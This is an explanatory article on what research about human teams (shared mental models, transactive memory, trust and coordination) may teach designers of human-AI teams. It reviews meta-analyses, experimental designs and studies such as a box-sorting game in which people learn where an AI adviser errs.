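# What research on human teams can teach designers of human-AI teams: shared mental models, trust and coordination

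## What is teamwork research, and what would it mean for a finding to transfer?

Teamwork research is the study of how people who depend on one another get a job done together, and why some groups do it better than others whose members are just as able. Most of it comes from psychologists and from human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment fit together. Their usual subjects are flight crews, warship control rooms, operating theatres and emergency services. Designers of AI systems have begun to borrow from this research now that these systems can plan, send messages and act on work that people are also doing.

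### The basic terms

A team is two or more members with distinct roles who depend on one another to reach a common goal. The dependence requirement excludes most things. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on AI in military teams, points out that a soldier with a gun, a helmet and a map is not a team. Several people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

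Taskwork is the job itself, and teamwork is the planning, communicating and adjusting that lets several members do it together. In a cockpit, flying the aircraft and plotting the course are taskwork. A navigator who sees that the pilot is busy and holds back a routine message is doing teamwork. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, observe that human teams have mostly used AI as a tool for taskwork.

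Researchers also distinguish team processes from emergent states. A team process is something members do together, such as planning, monitoring progress or backing one another up, and an observer can count instances of it on a recording. An emergent state is a property that a team develops by working together, such as trust or shared knowledge. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from questionnaires or behaviour.

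Much of the field turns on four ideas:

- **Shared mental models.** A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to explain and predict it. Members have a shared mental model when their pictures of the task and the team agree well enough for them to predict one another. Agreement is not accuracy, since a crew can share a wrong picture.
- **Transactive memory.** This is a division of knowledge among members, together with common awareness of who knows what. The term "team cognition" covers both this and shared mental models.
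- **Trust.** To trust is to be willing to be vulnerable to another's actions when one cannot fully check them. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or acting on the other's work, and the two can come apart: an overloaded operator may rely on a system she distrusts because she has no time to do anything else.
- **Coordination.** Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro defined it in 2001 as "orchestrating the sequence and timing of interdependent actions". It is explicit when members talk their actions into line, and implicit when they anticipate what others need without being asked.

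### Where the research came from

Field studies of military teams go back to the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Academies, and researchers of that period also followed submarine crews and Antarctic parties. Accidents later made the subject more urgent. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was occupied with a landing-gear fault and his crew failed to convey their worries about fuel. Ten people died. NASA held a workshop on cockpit crews the next year, and airlines later developed the training in crew communication now known as crew resource management.

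On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's systems had recorded the aircraft climbing, yet crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The US Navy responded with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, to study how teams in a ship's combat centre handle information under pressure. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who worked at the Navy's training research centre in Orlando, were among its leaders. In 1993 they and Sharolyn Converse published the chapter that later work on shared mental models usually cites. They listed four things for such models to cover: the equipment, the taskwork, the teamwork, and the teammates, including their knowledge, skills, attitudes and preferences.

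The shootdown brought money and a pressing problem to ideas that were already in circulation. Rouse and Morris had published their widely used definition of a mental model in 1985, and studies of tactical teams in training were already under way.

This history also limits what the findings cover. The teams in the classic studies mostly worked together for hours rather than weeks, in one place and with fixed roles. Even when every member is human, a result from a warship may well not apply to a six-month office project.

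### What counts as a human-AI team

In a human-AI team, an AI system fills at least one member's role and can act on the shared work. The National Academies committee accepts an AI system as a member if it takes on a role with responsibilities and works interdependently with the others. An AI member in this sense need not be humanlike or have equal authority, and the committee prefers to compare it to a working animal. Some critics still think the word "teammate" misleads users. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023) is stricter, reserving "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which also includes some social bond.

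The looser definition covers very different teams. In one, a software pilot in a drone simulator communicates with two human crew members only through text messages about altitude and airspeed. In another, a language-model agent rewrites one paragraph of a shared document while a colleague works on the next. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments by how the members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led and how messages flowed. Five types appeared at least three times each.

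| Type | Members | How the work runs | Example | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | The AI recommends, the person decides | Labelling photographs of dog breeds | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Different roles, everyone working closely together | Reconnaissance photography from an aircraft | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth, usually because neither can finish alone | A cooking game with the kitchen jobs split | 6 |
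| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Same role, shared lead | Scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League* | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | Same role, joint effort | A quiz that the group answers by consensus | 3 |

The largest group is also the most doubtful example of teamwork. A person who labels photographs with an AI system's advice could do the whole job alone, and it is hard to say what makes the system more than a tool. Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict definition, which requires unique capabilities and an AI that people see as a teammate, would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments. They also warn that a lesson about shared leadership from a *Rocket League* pair is unlikely to hold for the photograph labellers. Findings may therefore fail to transfer between human-AI teams, as well as from human teams to human-AI teams.

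### Three tests of transfer

The first research gap the National Academies committee listed in 2022 was transfer, meaning whether models of human teamwork, and the methods for improving it, suit human-AI teams. The committee proposed research on giving AI systems teamwork skills, such as offering relevant information unprompted and answering questions in terms that fit a colleague's expertise. It also proposed trying AI as a coordinator that assembles teams, flags conflicting goals and routes messages. The committee still counted understanding ordinary language as an obstacle, which language models have since largely removed. The question of transfer remains open. Hughes and Habli wrote in 2026 that which aspects of teaming can carry over from human teams is "yet to be determined".

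It helps to split the question into three: concept, mechanism and effect.

The test of concept is whether researchers can define and measure what a finding is about when one team member is an AI system. Hughes and Habli took their categories from research on human teams, and most fitted human-AI teams. "Physical distribution" did not, because it is unclear where a program is. They kept the name but recorded whether the person and the AI shared a room or a virtual environment, which is a different measurement.

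A finding passes the test of mechanism if the same cause is at work in human teams and human-AI teams. Designers can use this test to judge which practical advice still applies. Suppose that human crews improve by training together because each member learns the others' habits. Joint training will then help a human-AI team only if the AI system also learns the person's habits, or if it is enough for the person to learn the AI system's.

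The test of effect asks whether the same benefit follows, in speed, accuracy, safety or whatever the original finding promised.

A surgical nurse may put a clamp into the surgeon's hand before the surgeon asks for it. Researchers who study human teams call this implicit coordination and usually explain it by a shared mental model. The nurse knows the steps of the operation and this surgeon's habits, and the surgeon, knowing that, holds out a hand without looking up. Suppose a robotic arm took the nurse's place, with a camera and software that predicts the next instrument.

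The concept transfers easily, because an observer can count how many instruments arrive before a request and how many are correct. Whether the mechanism transfers is much less certain. The software may simply choose whatever came next most often in recordings of past operations, without representing what the surgeon is trying to do. In a routine operation nobody could tell the difference. If an artery starts to bleed, the nurse abandons the usual order because she sees the problem, while the software may keep offering the next instrument in the sequence. The effect can fail to transfer even when every prediction is right. A surgeon who is unsure of the arm will glance up to check each instrument, which uses the attention that anticipation was supposed to save. The benefit could also have a different cause, such as the arm never tiring. That would still be a good reason to buy the arm, but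 it would not be evidence that findings about nurses explain the benefit.

In a real experiment close to this example, researchers put a software pilot, built in the 2010s from a computational model of human thinking, into a three-member drone crew. According to the National Academies committee, the software could communicate in restricted English but did not anticipate what its human colleagues needed to know. They had to ask, which delayed the work on each target. The human members then gradually adopted the software's way of working, and coordination broke down across the crew. Researchers could measure anticipation in this crew, but the mechanism was missing, so the crew did not get the benefit. The software predates language-model agents, so the result shows how a lack of anticipation can harm a crew but not whether a current system would lack it. A later review of 104 studies, *From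 testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), describes drone-crew research in which a stable order of messages mattered more than rigid timing.

### How the experiments are built

Researchers have three ways to supply the AI member, and the choice limits which of the tests an experiment can address.

In the hidden-person design, known as "Wizard of Oz", participants believe they are dealing with a machine while a person secretly operates it. *Researching interactions between humans and machines* says the method gives researchers full control over what participants see and lets them study abilities that nobody has built yet. It also warns that the method can raise false expectations of real machines and that it partly turns the encounter into communication between two people.

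In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, Musick and colleagues (2021) studied 46 teams made up only of people, but led participants in two conditions to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. Interviews afterwards brought out different themes in the different conditions. According to Kargarnovin and colleagues' summary of the study, people who thought they had AI teammates reported more positive views of them and coordinated better. The study is good evidence about how believing a teammate is an AI affects people, but it provides no evidence about how AI systems behave because the experiment didn't include any.

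A scripted agent follows rules that the experimenters fix in advance, so they can decide exactly when it errs and change nothing else. Bansal and colleagues did this in 2019 with a simulated adviser in a box-sorting game, and found that people worked better with an adviser whose errors followed a simple, stable pattern. Scripted agents can help isolate a mechanism on the human side, but they cannot show whether real systems err in patterns that people can learn.

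When a study uses a working system, participants meet the machine's actual behaviour, including failures that no experimenter would have thought to script. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a drone-simulator study that compared crews that had a working software teammate with crews that had a novice or a trained expert in the same seat. The crews with the software teammate volunteered less information to one another. Only this design can test all three parts of transfer at once. However, the result applies to one system at one date, and the cause of a difference is hard to identify because a real system differs from a person in many ways at once.

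Language models have changed the choice between these designs. A Northwestern University project is replacing the hidden person of earlier studies with a language-model teammate in a group chat, and *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration* (2025) presents a platform for adding working agents to classic experiments on human collaboration. When an agent can hold a conversation, researchers no longer need a hidden person to supply that ability, and the remaining reason to use one is experimental control.

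### How much of the evidence is simulated

Much of the research on human-agent teams uses constructed tasks, called testbeds, which Chung, Holder and colleagues surveyed in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Human-Agent Teaming Testbeds* (2026). Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) reports that the review covered 103 testbeds from 235 studies. Of these testbeds, 58 paired one person with one agent, and only 8 had several people and several agents. Because the review covers only testbeds, these figures do not show what share of all the evidence comes from artificial settings.

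Of the 54 experiments Hughes and Habli reviewed, 29 used an experimental or simulated set-up, 17 a commercial video game, 6 a game or platform made for the study, and 2 an educational setting such as coursework. Their search included only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, but an older sample looks similar. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics* covers 68 empirical papers from 2004 to 2021, including three case studies and two studies based on interviews. More than half of the 68 concerned the military.

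Kargarnovin and colleagues see a move since 2020 towards applied, high-stakes settings, with aviation and defence at 12 per cent of the studies they reviewed, emergency response at 11 and healthcare at 9. These labels record the setting or intended use of a task, so even a rescue mission on a laboratory screen counts as emergency response. The reviewers call for studies that follow teams over time and in their real surroundings.

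Simulations are reasonably suited to testing whether a concept can be measured and which mechanism is at work, because both require control, but they are poorly suited to showing whether a benefit lasts. In the testbeds that Chung and colleagues surveyed, relations within the team stayed the same throughout. A person led in most of them, and only two let either the person or the agent lead. Researchers can learn little from such experiments about teams whose members swap jobs or spend months learning one another's habits.

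## What makes human teams perform well?

Human teams tend to perform better when their members understand the work the same way, know who knows what, and trust one another. These links are moderate, and most of the evidence is correlational.

### A test in a flight simulator

Mathieu and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, studied 56 pairs of undergraduates flying missions in a combat flight simulation on a personal computer. Lim and Klein (2006), who studied combat teams, report that theorists expect shared mental models to help when events move too fast for discussion.

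To measure the models, the researchers had each student fill in a grid alone. The grid lists the main concepts of a job along both sides, and the student rates how closely the two concepts in each pair are related. Eight concepts make 28 pairs. One student might see a close connection between airspeed and turning while the partner sees almost none. A network algorithm treats the ratings as links of different strengths and calculates how well the partners' networks match, regardless of whether either is accurate. The researchers measured models of the task separately from models of the team.

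Pairs whose mental models agreed more, about either the task or the team, went on to work together and perform better. Mathieu and colleagues found that team process "fully mediated" this link, meaning that once they accounted for how well a pair worked together, agreement between the models had no further detectable connection with effectiveness. This fits the idea that shared models help by improving planning, communication and adjustment.

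However, the researchers measured agreement and did not manipulate it. Two students who had both played a lot of flight games would probably agree about the task and also fly well, even if agreement had no effect on their flying. The sample of 56 pairs was also small for showing that there is no direct effect, since a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about .26.

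Results from working teams were slightly different. Mathieu et al. tested 422 air traffic controllers in 43 US Navy teams and found that teams whose members had similar models of the task were more effective. Similar models of the team made no difference alone, but they strengthened the benefit of similar task models. Collective efficacy, a team's belief in its own ability, mediated the link between task models and effectiveness. Shared knowledge may therefore affect performance in more than one way.

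### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives larger samples more weight. Meta-analyses of teams usually report a corrected correlation, written ρ. Imprecise measures make two things look less closely related than they are, so researchers use ρ to estimate what the correlation would be with perfect measures.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 teams. Team cognition had a corrected correlation of .38 with performance (.33 before correction) and .43 with team process. Transactive memory, the division of knowledge among team members, predicted performance better than shared mental models did (.44 against .32). The gap was wider for team process (.62 against .29). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected this order, reasoning that a division of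 knowledge exists only at the level of the team and should therefore be a better guide to what the team can do.

These results do not support full mediation, in which team cognition affects performance only through team process. Under full mediation, the correlation between cognition and performance would be roughly the product of the correlations for the two steps. Cognition correlates .43 with process, and process correlates .29 with performance in a 2008 meta-analysis by LePine and colleagues. The expected correlation between cognition and performance is therefore about .12, but the pooled correlation is .38.

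DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus reached a similar result using regression. Team process and cohesion (members' attraction to the team) together accounted for 11.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent. This may be because process measures capture visible behaviour and miss members who silently anticipate each other. The calculation combines correlations from separate meta-analyses of different teams, so the percentages are rough estimates.

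Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, updated the analysis with nearly twice as many studies. The overall correlation with performance changed little, to .35, and adding cognition to process and cohesion still explained another 5 percentage points of the variation in performance. But shared mental models now correlated more strongly with performance (.39) than transactive memory did (.29), reversing the earlier order. Transactive memory still had the stronger correlation with team process, at .44 compared with .32 for shared mental models. The researchers suggest that today's specialised and scattered teams depend more on a common understanding of the problem.

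There are reasons to doubt the reversal. The new average includes the old studies, so a weighted calculation can roughly estimate the average for results added since 2010. For transactive memory, that estimate is about .17 before correction, compared with .37 in the original set. This is a very large drop for a concept that many researchers measured with the same questionnaire. The counts of 62 and 55 results for the two kinds of knowledge are also swapped between the paper's text and its table, so a labelling error is possible. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same five researchers and a sixth, still describes transactive memory as the stronger predictor and cites the 2010 analysis. This ordering is therefore not a good reason for a designer to favour one kind of knowledge over the other.

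Niler and colleagues pooled 107 studies of 7,778 teams and again found an overall correlation of .35 with performance, ranging from .22 to .42 across types of team. Both later analyses started from the 65 studies in the 2010 analysis, so the three papers' findings are not independent.

Teams whose members trust one another tend to perform better. De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016), in *Trust and team performance*, pooled 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a corrected correlation of .30 between members' trust in one another and team performance. The link remained after they controlled for trust in the leader and the team's past performance. It held both for trust based on evidence of competence and for trust based on emotional ties.

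The weakest result is for adaptation, or how well a team performs after its circumstances change. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) reports a 2017 meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues in which team cognition correlated only .19 with adaptive performance. The correlation was .13 for shared mental models alone, .30 for transactive memory and .34 for team behaviour.

This is a problem for the theory because Lim and Klein list unpredictable and novel tasks among those where shared models should help. Perhaps members who agree on how the work normally goes have little advantage when it changes, and may take longer to notice the change. Knowing whom to ask would still be useful. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

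### What a correlation of .35 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. A correlation of .35 between team cognition and performance means they share about 12 per cent, so about 88 per cent of the variation in performance between teams is associated with other factors.

If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .35 means that a team above the median for team cognition has a 61 per cent chance of also being above the median for performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Nearly four in ten teams with above-median cognition therefore perform below the median. The formula for the chance is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

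| What researchers compared | Corrected correlation | Chance of being in the better half | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team cognition and performance | .35 | 61% | Niler and colleagues |
| Team cognition and team process | .38 | 62% | Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues |
| Trust and performance | .30 | 60% | De Jong and colleagues |
| Team process and performance | .29 | 59% | LePine and colleagues |
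| Transactive memory and adaptation | .30 | 60% | Christian and colleagues |
| Shared mental models and adaptation | .13 | 54% | Christian and colleagues |

Differences of this size can matter to a navy or a hospital group with hundreds of teams, but they are little help in predicting how any single team will perform. The corrected figures also estimate what the correlation would be with perfect measures, which nobody has. Someone who used a real test of team cognition to pick out good teams would get the uncorrected correlation, about .30 in the 2017 and 2021 analyses.

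### Weaknesses in the evidence

Good performance may produce shared knowledge as well as result from it. Niler and colleagues leave this question open. Some of their studies measured everything at one time, so they cannot show which came first, though many others were experiments or followed teams over time. The trust result is a little stronger because De Jong and colleagues controlled for past performance, which makes it harder to explain trust as a result of earlier success. Even so, ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary of their paper for managers, notes that the underlying studies cannot establish cause. Controlled trials of team training come closer to doing so because the researchers decide which teams receive the training.

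Many studies also rely on questionnaires. A researcher may ask members to rate statements such as "We understand each other" instead of comparing two people's grids. A team that has just done well is likely to agree, whatever its members know. Niler and colleagues separated the two methods in two groups of teams. Correlations with performance were .35 and .50 for rating scales, and .22 and .26 for methods that map how members organise their knowledge. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had found no such difference among studies of shared mental models, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

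The problem may be worse for transactive memory. The usual questionnaire asks members how specialised their knowledge is, how much they believe one another, and how smoothly they coordinate. Smooth coordination is already a team process, so part of the link between transactive memory and team process may come from measuring the same thing twice. As a rough check, broad measures of transactive memory in the 2010 data correlated .47 with objective performance, while measures of specialisation alone correlated .29, though the lower figure is based on only five results.

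The correlation between team cognition and performance also depends on how performance is measured. In the 2010 analysis, team cognition correlated .44 with subjective ratings, such as a supervisor's evaluation, and .31 with objective results, such as a simulation score or the number of targets destroyed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted this gap. Raters who see members anticipating each other may give the team a higher score for that reason alone, and objective results also depend on things outside a team's control. The correlation between shared mental models and objective performance was only .26, which is the most relevant figure for a designer who wants a human-AI team to produce better results and not just receive higher ratings.

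In a companion meta-analysis on how to measure shared mental models, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) call measurement "the thorn in the side" of the field. Trust is also hard to measure. *Measuring team trust*, a review of the available measures, argues that researchers need more clarity about how to measure trust before they draw important conclusions or design interventions.

Many of the teams consisted of students who met for a few hours, but Niler and colleagues found no significant difference between the correlations for teams that worked together for hours (.31), weeks (.30), months (.38) and years (.30). Morrissette's *Team trust and team performance* pooled 84 studies of real educational and work teams and found a corrected correlation of .40 between trust and performance, so that link does not depend on artificial laboratory groups. However, the educational teams were still made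 up of students, and the results varied significantly from study to study. In *Trust and performance in business teams*, Morrissette (2020) also criticises earlier meta-analyses for treating whole organisations as equivalent to teams and for counting outcomes such as satisfaction as performance.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus calculated that it would take 396 unpublished studies with null results to reduce the correlation between team cognition and performance to .05. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole correlation, but far fewer missing studies could have inflated it.

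### When shared knowledge and trust matter most

To explain why team cognition matters more in some teams than in others, Niler and colleagues argue that shared knowledge is one of several things that can hold a team together. If a clear leader settles disagreements, members can follow the leader without all understanding the work in the same way. Members with similar backgrounds may also understand one another from the start. Shared knowledge should therefore predict performance best in teams that have no such substitute.

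| Type of team | Correlation between team cognition and performance | Comparison group | Does it fit the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members differ in gender, age or similar categories | .42 (8 results) | Members alike: .32 (12) | Yes |
| Members depend heavily on people outside the team | .41 (17) | Little dependence: .32 (66) | Yes |
| Clear line of authority | .28 (13) | Members lead themselves: .35 (74) | Yes |
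| Members have different expertise | .29 (19) | Similar expertise: .36 (7) | No significant difference |
| Members work at different times | .22 (6) | Same time: .36 (70) | No, the reverse |

The last row contradicts Niler and colleagues' prediction that shared knowledge would matter more when members are apart, since they have fewer chances to catch misunderstandings. Shared knowledge mattered less when members were separated in time, and also when teams communicated through technology. Niler and colleagues suggest that chat logs, shared documents and patient records substitute for shared knowledge, because they hold information that members would otherwise have to remember. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, and the argument needs a new test because it can explain either outcome. They also suggest that teams who work face to face may do different work, such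 as surgery or flying, in which shared knowledge matters more.

The rows that do fit are weaker evidence than they look. Niler and colleagues counted a difference as meaningful if one group's correlation fell outside the other group's confidence interval, the range of values plausible given the data. For authority, the correlation for teams with a clear leader (.28) falls just below the interval for teams that lead themselves (.30 to .39), but the correlation for teams that lead themselves (.35) falls inside the interval for teams with a clear leader (.16 to .40). Dependence on outsiders is the only row where each group's correlation falls outside the other's interval.

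The authority result has further problems. It appeared only in studies that used rating scales, and differences in authority explained no additional variation once the researchers controlled for how each study defined and measured team cognition. The counts in the paper's tables are also inconsistent. One table has 74 results from teams with small differences in authority and 13 from teams with large differences, while a later breakdown has 30 and 59.

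De Jong and colleagues found that the link between trust and team performance varied with how much members depended on one another, how concentrated authority was, and how much members' skills differed. ScienceForWork reports that the link was strongest where a few people held the authority to decide and weakest where members could work independently. Agility Visual's *What is trust in teams?*, an overview from a software company, adds that the link was stronger when members' skills differed more.

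Costa, Fulmer and Anderson (2018), in *Trust in Work Teams*, explain that when people cannot finish a job without one another, the team's success depends on their interactions, and trust makes those interactions easier. The same reasoning could extend to skill and authority. A member who lacks a colleague's skill cannot easily check that colleague's work, and a leader who decides for others needs them to carry the decision out.

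When authority is concentrated, shared knowledge therefore seems to matter slightly less and trust seems to matter more. These findings are compatible because a leader can tell members what to do next, which is part of what shared knowledge provides, but giving orders doesn't help the leader judge whether the work behind a colleague's answer is sound.

### A person in command of an AI system

All these correlations come from human teams, so applying them to a human-AI team is an inference. In a human-AI team, a dispatcher might direct an AI system that plans ambulance routes. She makes the decisions, and the system does calculations that she could not do herself.

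Niler's result on authority predicts that a match between the dispatcher's picture of the work and the system's will matter a little less than it would between equals. Taken at face value, it means a team in the better half for team cognition would have a 59 per cent chance of being in the better half for performance, instead of 61 per cent. The result on expertise gives no clear prediction because the difference between the two groups was not significant.

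The substitution argument also gives a reason to expect no reduction. Command can replace shared knowledge only when the commander knows enough to give the right order. The dispatcher can decide which patient comes first, but she cannot correct a routing method she does not understand. She would still need to know what the system does well and where it tends to fail, which is closer to transactive memory than to a shared model of the task. She and the system also have no common training or experience to rely on, which, according to this argument, makes shared knowledge more valuable.

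De Jong's findings support a firmer prediction about trust. The dispatcher holds the authority, her skills differ greatly from the system's, and neither can finish the job alone. In human teams, all three conditions are associated with a stronger link between trust and performance. If the same is true of human-AI teams, her trust in the system should predict the team's results better than trust does in a group of equals who could do one another's jobs.

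Only part of the explanation for this would carry over to human-AI teams. According to ScienceForWork's summary, people who do not trust their colleagues spend effort protecting their own interests and may hold back their skills to avoid criticism. The dispatcher might do this if she expected to be blamed for the system's mistakes, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of route-planning software. Costa and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by De Jong and Dirks, in which team trust improved performance only when members trusted one another to a similar degree. It is unclear what a similar degree of trust would mean when one of the two members is software.

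Researchers could test these predictions by varying who has the final say and how far the skills overlap, then checking whether the correlations change. This is impractical for shared knowledge, because they would need about 2,600 teams in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between correlations of .28 and .35 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need far fewer teams if they gave the shared knowledge to some and withheld it from others, since about 64 per condition is enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

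## Can a person and an AI system share a mental model?

A person and an AI system can share a mental model in the limited sense that each can come to act as the other expects. The evidence that people can do this is stronger than the evidence that AI systems can. People can learn where an AI system goes wrong, and teams do better when the pattern of errors is easy to learn. Researchers have also built AI systems that infer what a person is trying to do. In two recent experiments, this ability improved how people felt about working with the system but did not significantly improve the team's results.

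### What the model covers

According to Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, the four things that Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse listed in 1993 amount to as many as four models in each team member's head. In a two-person ambulance crew, the equipment model covers how the infusion pump works and what its alarms mean. The task model covers the steps in treating a cardiac arrest and what to do if one of them fails. The model of team members covers what a colleague is like, for instance that he finds veins quickly but forgets to restock. The interaction model covers what the two expect of each other, such as who calls the hospital and when. Later researchers often reduce the four to a task model and a team model.

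Researchers can score these models for similarity or for accuracy. Suppose both crew members give identical answers to ten questions about their equipment, but three of the answers are wrong. Their similarity is 100 per cent and their accuracy is 70 per cent. One of their shared mistakes is to think that a certain alarm on the pump means an empty bag, when it means a blocked line. When the alarm sounds, one of them unhooks the old bag while the other reaches for a new one, without needing to speak. They coordinate perfectly, but the patient still gets no drug because changing the bag doesn't clear the line.

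Similar mental models are enough when any convention will work, such as which side to pass on in a corridor. When the facts determine the right answer, as with the pump, the team's models also need to be accurate. Accuracy is harder to score than similarity because it requires an answer key. Researchers often use an expert's answers, which may differ from the ideal.

### When one member is software

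Human colleagues form models of each other, but an AI system may have no model of the person it works with. Andrews and colleagues define a system's task model as the parts that represent the outside world, and by that definition nearly every AI system has one. But they note that a system built for a specific task generally makes no inferences about its users, so it has nothing like a team model. For example, a program that plans ambulance routes can represent every street in a city but contain no information about the dispatcher.

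The person then has to do most of the adjusting. Two colleagues who disagree about how often to report can compromise, but if a program always reports every thirty seconds, the user has to learn to expect that. Andrews and colleagues conclude that wherever an AI system's behaviour is fixed, the accuracy of the person's model is what matters. In this respect the dispatcher learns about the route planner much as she learns about her radio, and the team model and the equipment model become harder to distinguish.

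Methods for measuring people's mental models are also hard to apply to AI systems. Mathieu et al. could compare two students because both filled in the same grid of concepts. In 2022, Andrews and colleagues wrote that an AI system could not easily complete a rating scale or take part in an interview, and that eye tracking would make no sense for one. A system that stores its knowledge as logical statements can print them out, but a neural network has no such list. Andrews and colleagues found no study that had collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team, and no version of the shared mental model concept that had been quantitatively linked to better performance in human-AI teams. A 2018 study by Hanna and Richards had reported positive correlations, but it measured shared understanding by asking people whether they felt it was there.

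Language models have removed part of this obstacle, since one can fill in a grid of 28 pairs in seconds. But its ratings are useful only if they predict what it does on the task, which researchers would have to check. People's reports about their own thinking are unreliable too. Andrews and colleagues report that most researchers prefer to measure a mental model by the expectations it produces, because they think those expectations are what improve performance. This suggests a fairer test for mixed teams, in which a researcher stops the work at twenty points, asks the person and the AI system to predict each other's next action, and counts how many predictions are correct.

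### From a common data structure to compatible action

"Sharing" can mean several things in a human-AI team. Most literally, it means that members use the same data structure. In *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams* (2017), Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams proposed giving artificial agents explicit records of the task and the team, including an estimate of a person's workload based on heart rate. Robots can read and write such records in common memory. Gervits and colleagues built a version for several robots and in 2020 reported benefits in a virtual task with a human.

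But a person cannot load the file. Andrews and colleagues point out that the robots in the 2020 study shared a model with each other, and that nobody measured the human's mental model. A robot's detailed model of a person may be useful, but it is not a shared model until someone has compared it with the person's own.

Jonker and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2010, under which two models are shared to the extent that they produce the same answers to the same questions, however each member arrives at them. For example, a nurse and a neural network could both answer that the clamp comes next. The definition applies equally to people and AI systems, and it allows for partial sharing. Its weakness is that researchers can compare answers only for the questions they think to ask.

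The loosest meaning of sharing a mental model is compatible action, where members' expectations fit together well enough that they don't disrupt each other. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, studied a three-member human-AI team with a chain of command and found that incompatible models made the members' joint work worse. Compatible action is the easiest kind to observe, but observing it reveals the least about the mechanism, as with the robotic arm that simply hands over instruments in the usual order.

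*Let's Think Together!* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2022) studied shared mental models, performance and trust in teams that included software agents. According to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, the study compared all-human teams with teams of two people and one agent and teams of one person and two agents. Members' understanding developed over repeated rounds, and the teams with agents needed clear communication about goals and discussion focused on actions. However, the researchers could not evaluate the agents' mental models, so in teams with only one person they had no second model to compare with that person's.

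Another experiment by Schelble and colleagues, reported in *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (2023), does provide figures for similarity. It tested what happens when people perceive a teammate as artificial. Team models had an average similarity of 0.31 in human-only teams and 0.26 in teams with an AI teammate, with a standard deviation of 0.09 in each. The scores appear to come from 15 teams of each kind. If so, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Task models were about equally similar in both kinds of team.

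Performance can also improve without any clear change in shared knowledge. In *I See You*, another of Schelble's studies, teams managed a simulated emergency response. Teams with agents outperformed human-only teams, and those with more than one agent did best, but the results for the similarity of team models were inconclusive. The better performance may have come from automation, because the agents were good at the job, rather than from a shared model.

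### Learning where an AI system errs

A user who gets advice from an AI system mainly needs to know when the advice is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A user who knows this boundary can accept the good answers and override the bad ones, even without knowing how the system works.

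The researchers studied how people learn this boundary by running their box-sorting game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes move along an assembly line, and an adviser named Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player either accepts the label or presses "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. They assigned the true labels at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves and could only make money by working out which objects Marvin got wrong.

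Most players improved with practice, but unevenly. In one player's game, Marvin erred on every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She then learned about the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and only after that began to distrust Marvin on all small circles. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

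Several things made the boundary harder to learn. Players earned less when Marvin's errors took two rules to describe (red squares and small circles) instead of one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. Randomness in the errors hindered learning most when it occurred on both sides of the boundary. If Marvin erred on 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on the others, players still improved steadily. If he also erred on 15 per cent of the objects outside the pattern, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to half.

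Because Marvin was a scripted agent, the experiment is good evidence about cause. But Bansal and colleagues hired only 25 workers for each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. Some of those players may have tried hard and failed to find the pattern, so the results probably overstate how easy learning is. Marvin's mistakes were also much more regular than a language model's, which rarely follow two visible features. The condition with errors on both sides of the boundary is probably the closest match to a language model, and players learned least in that condition.

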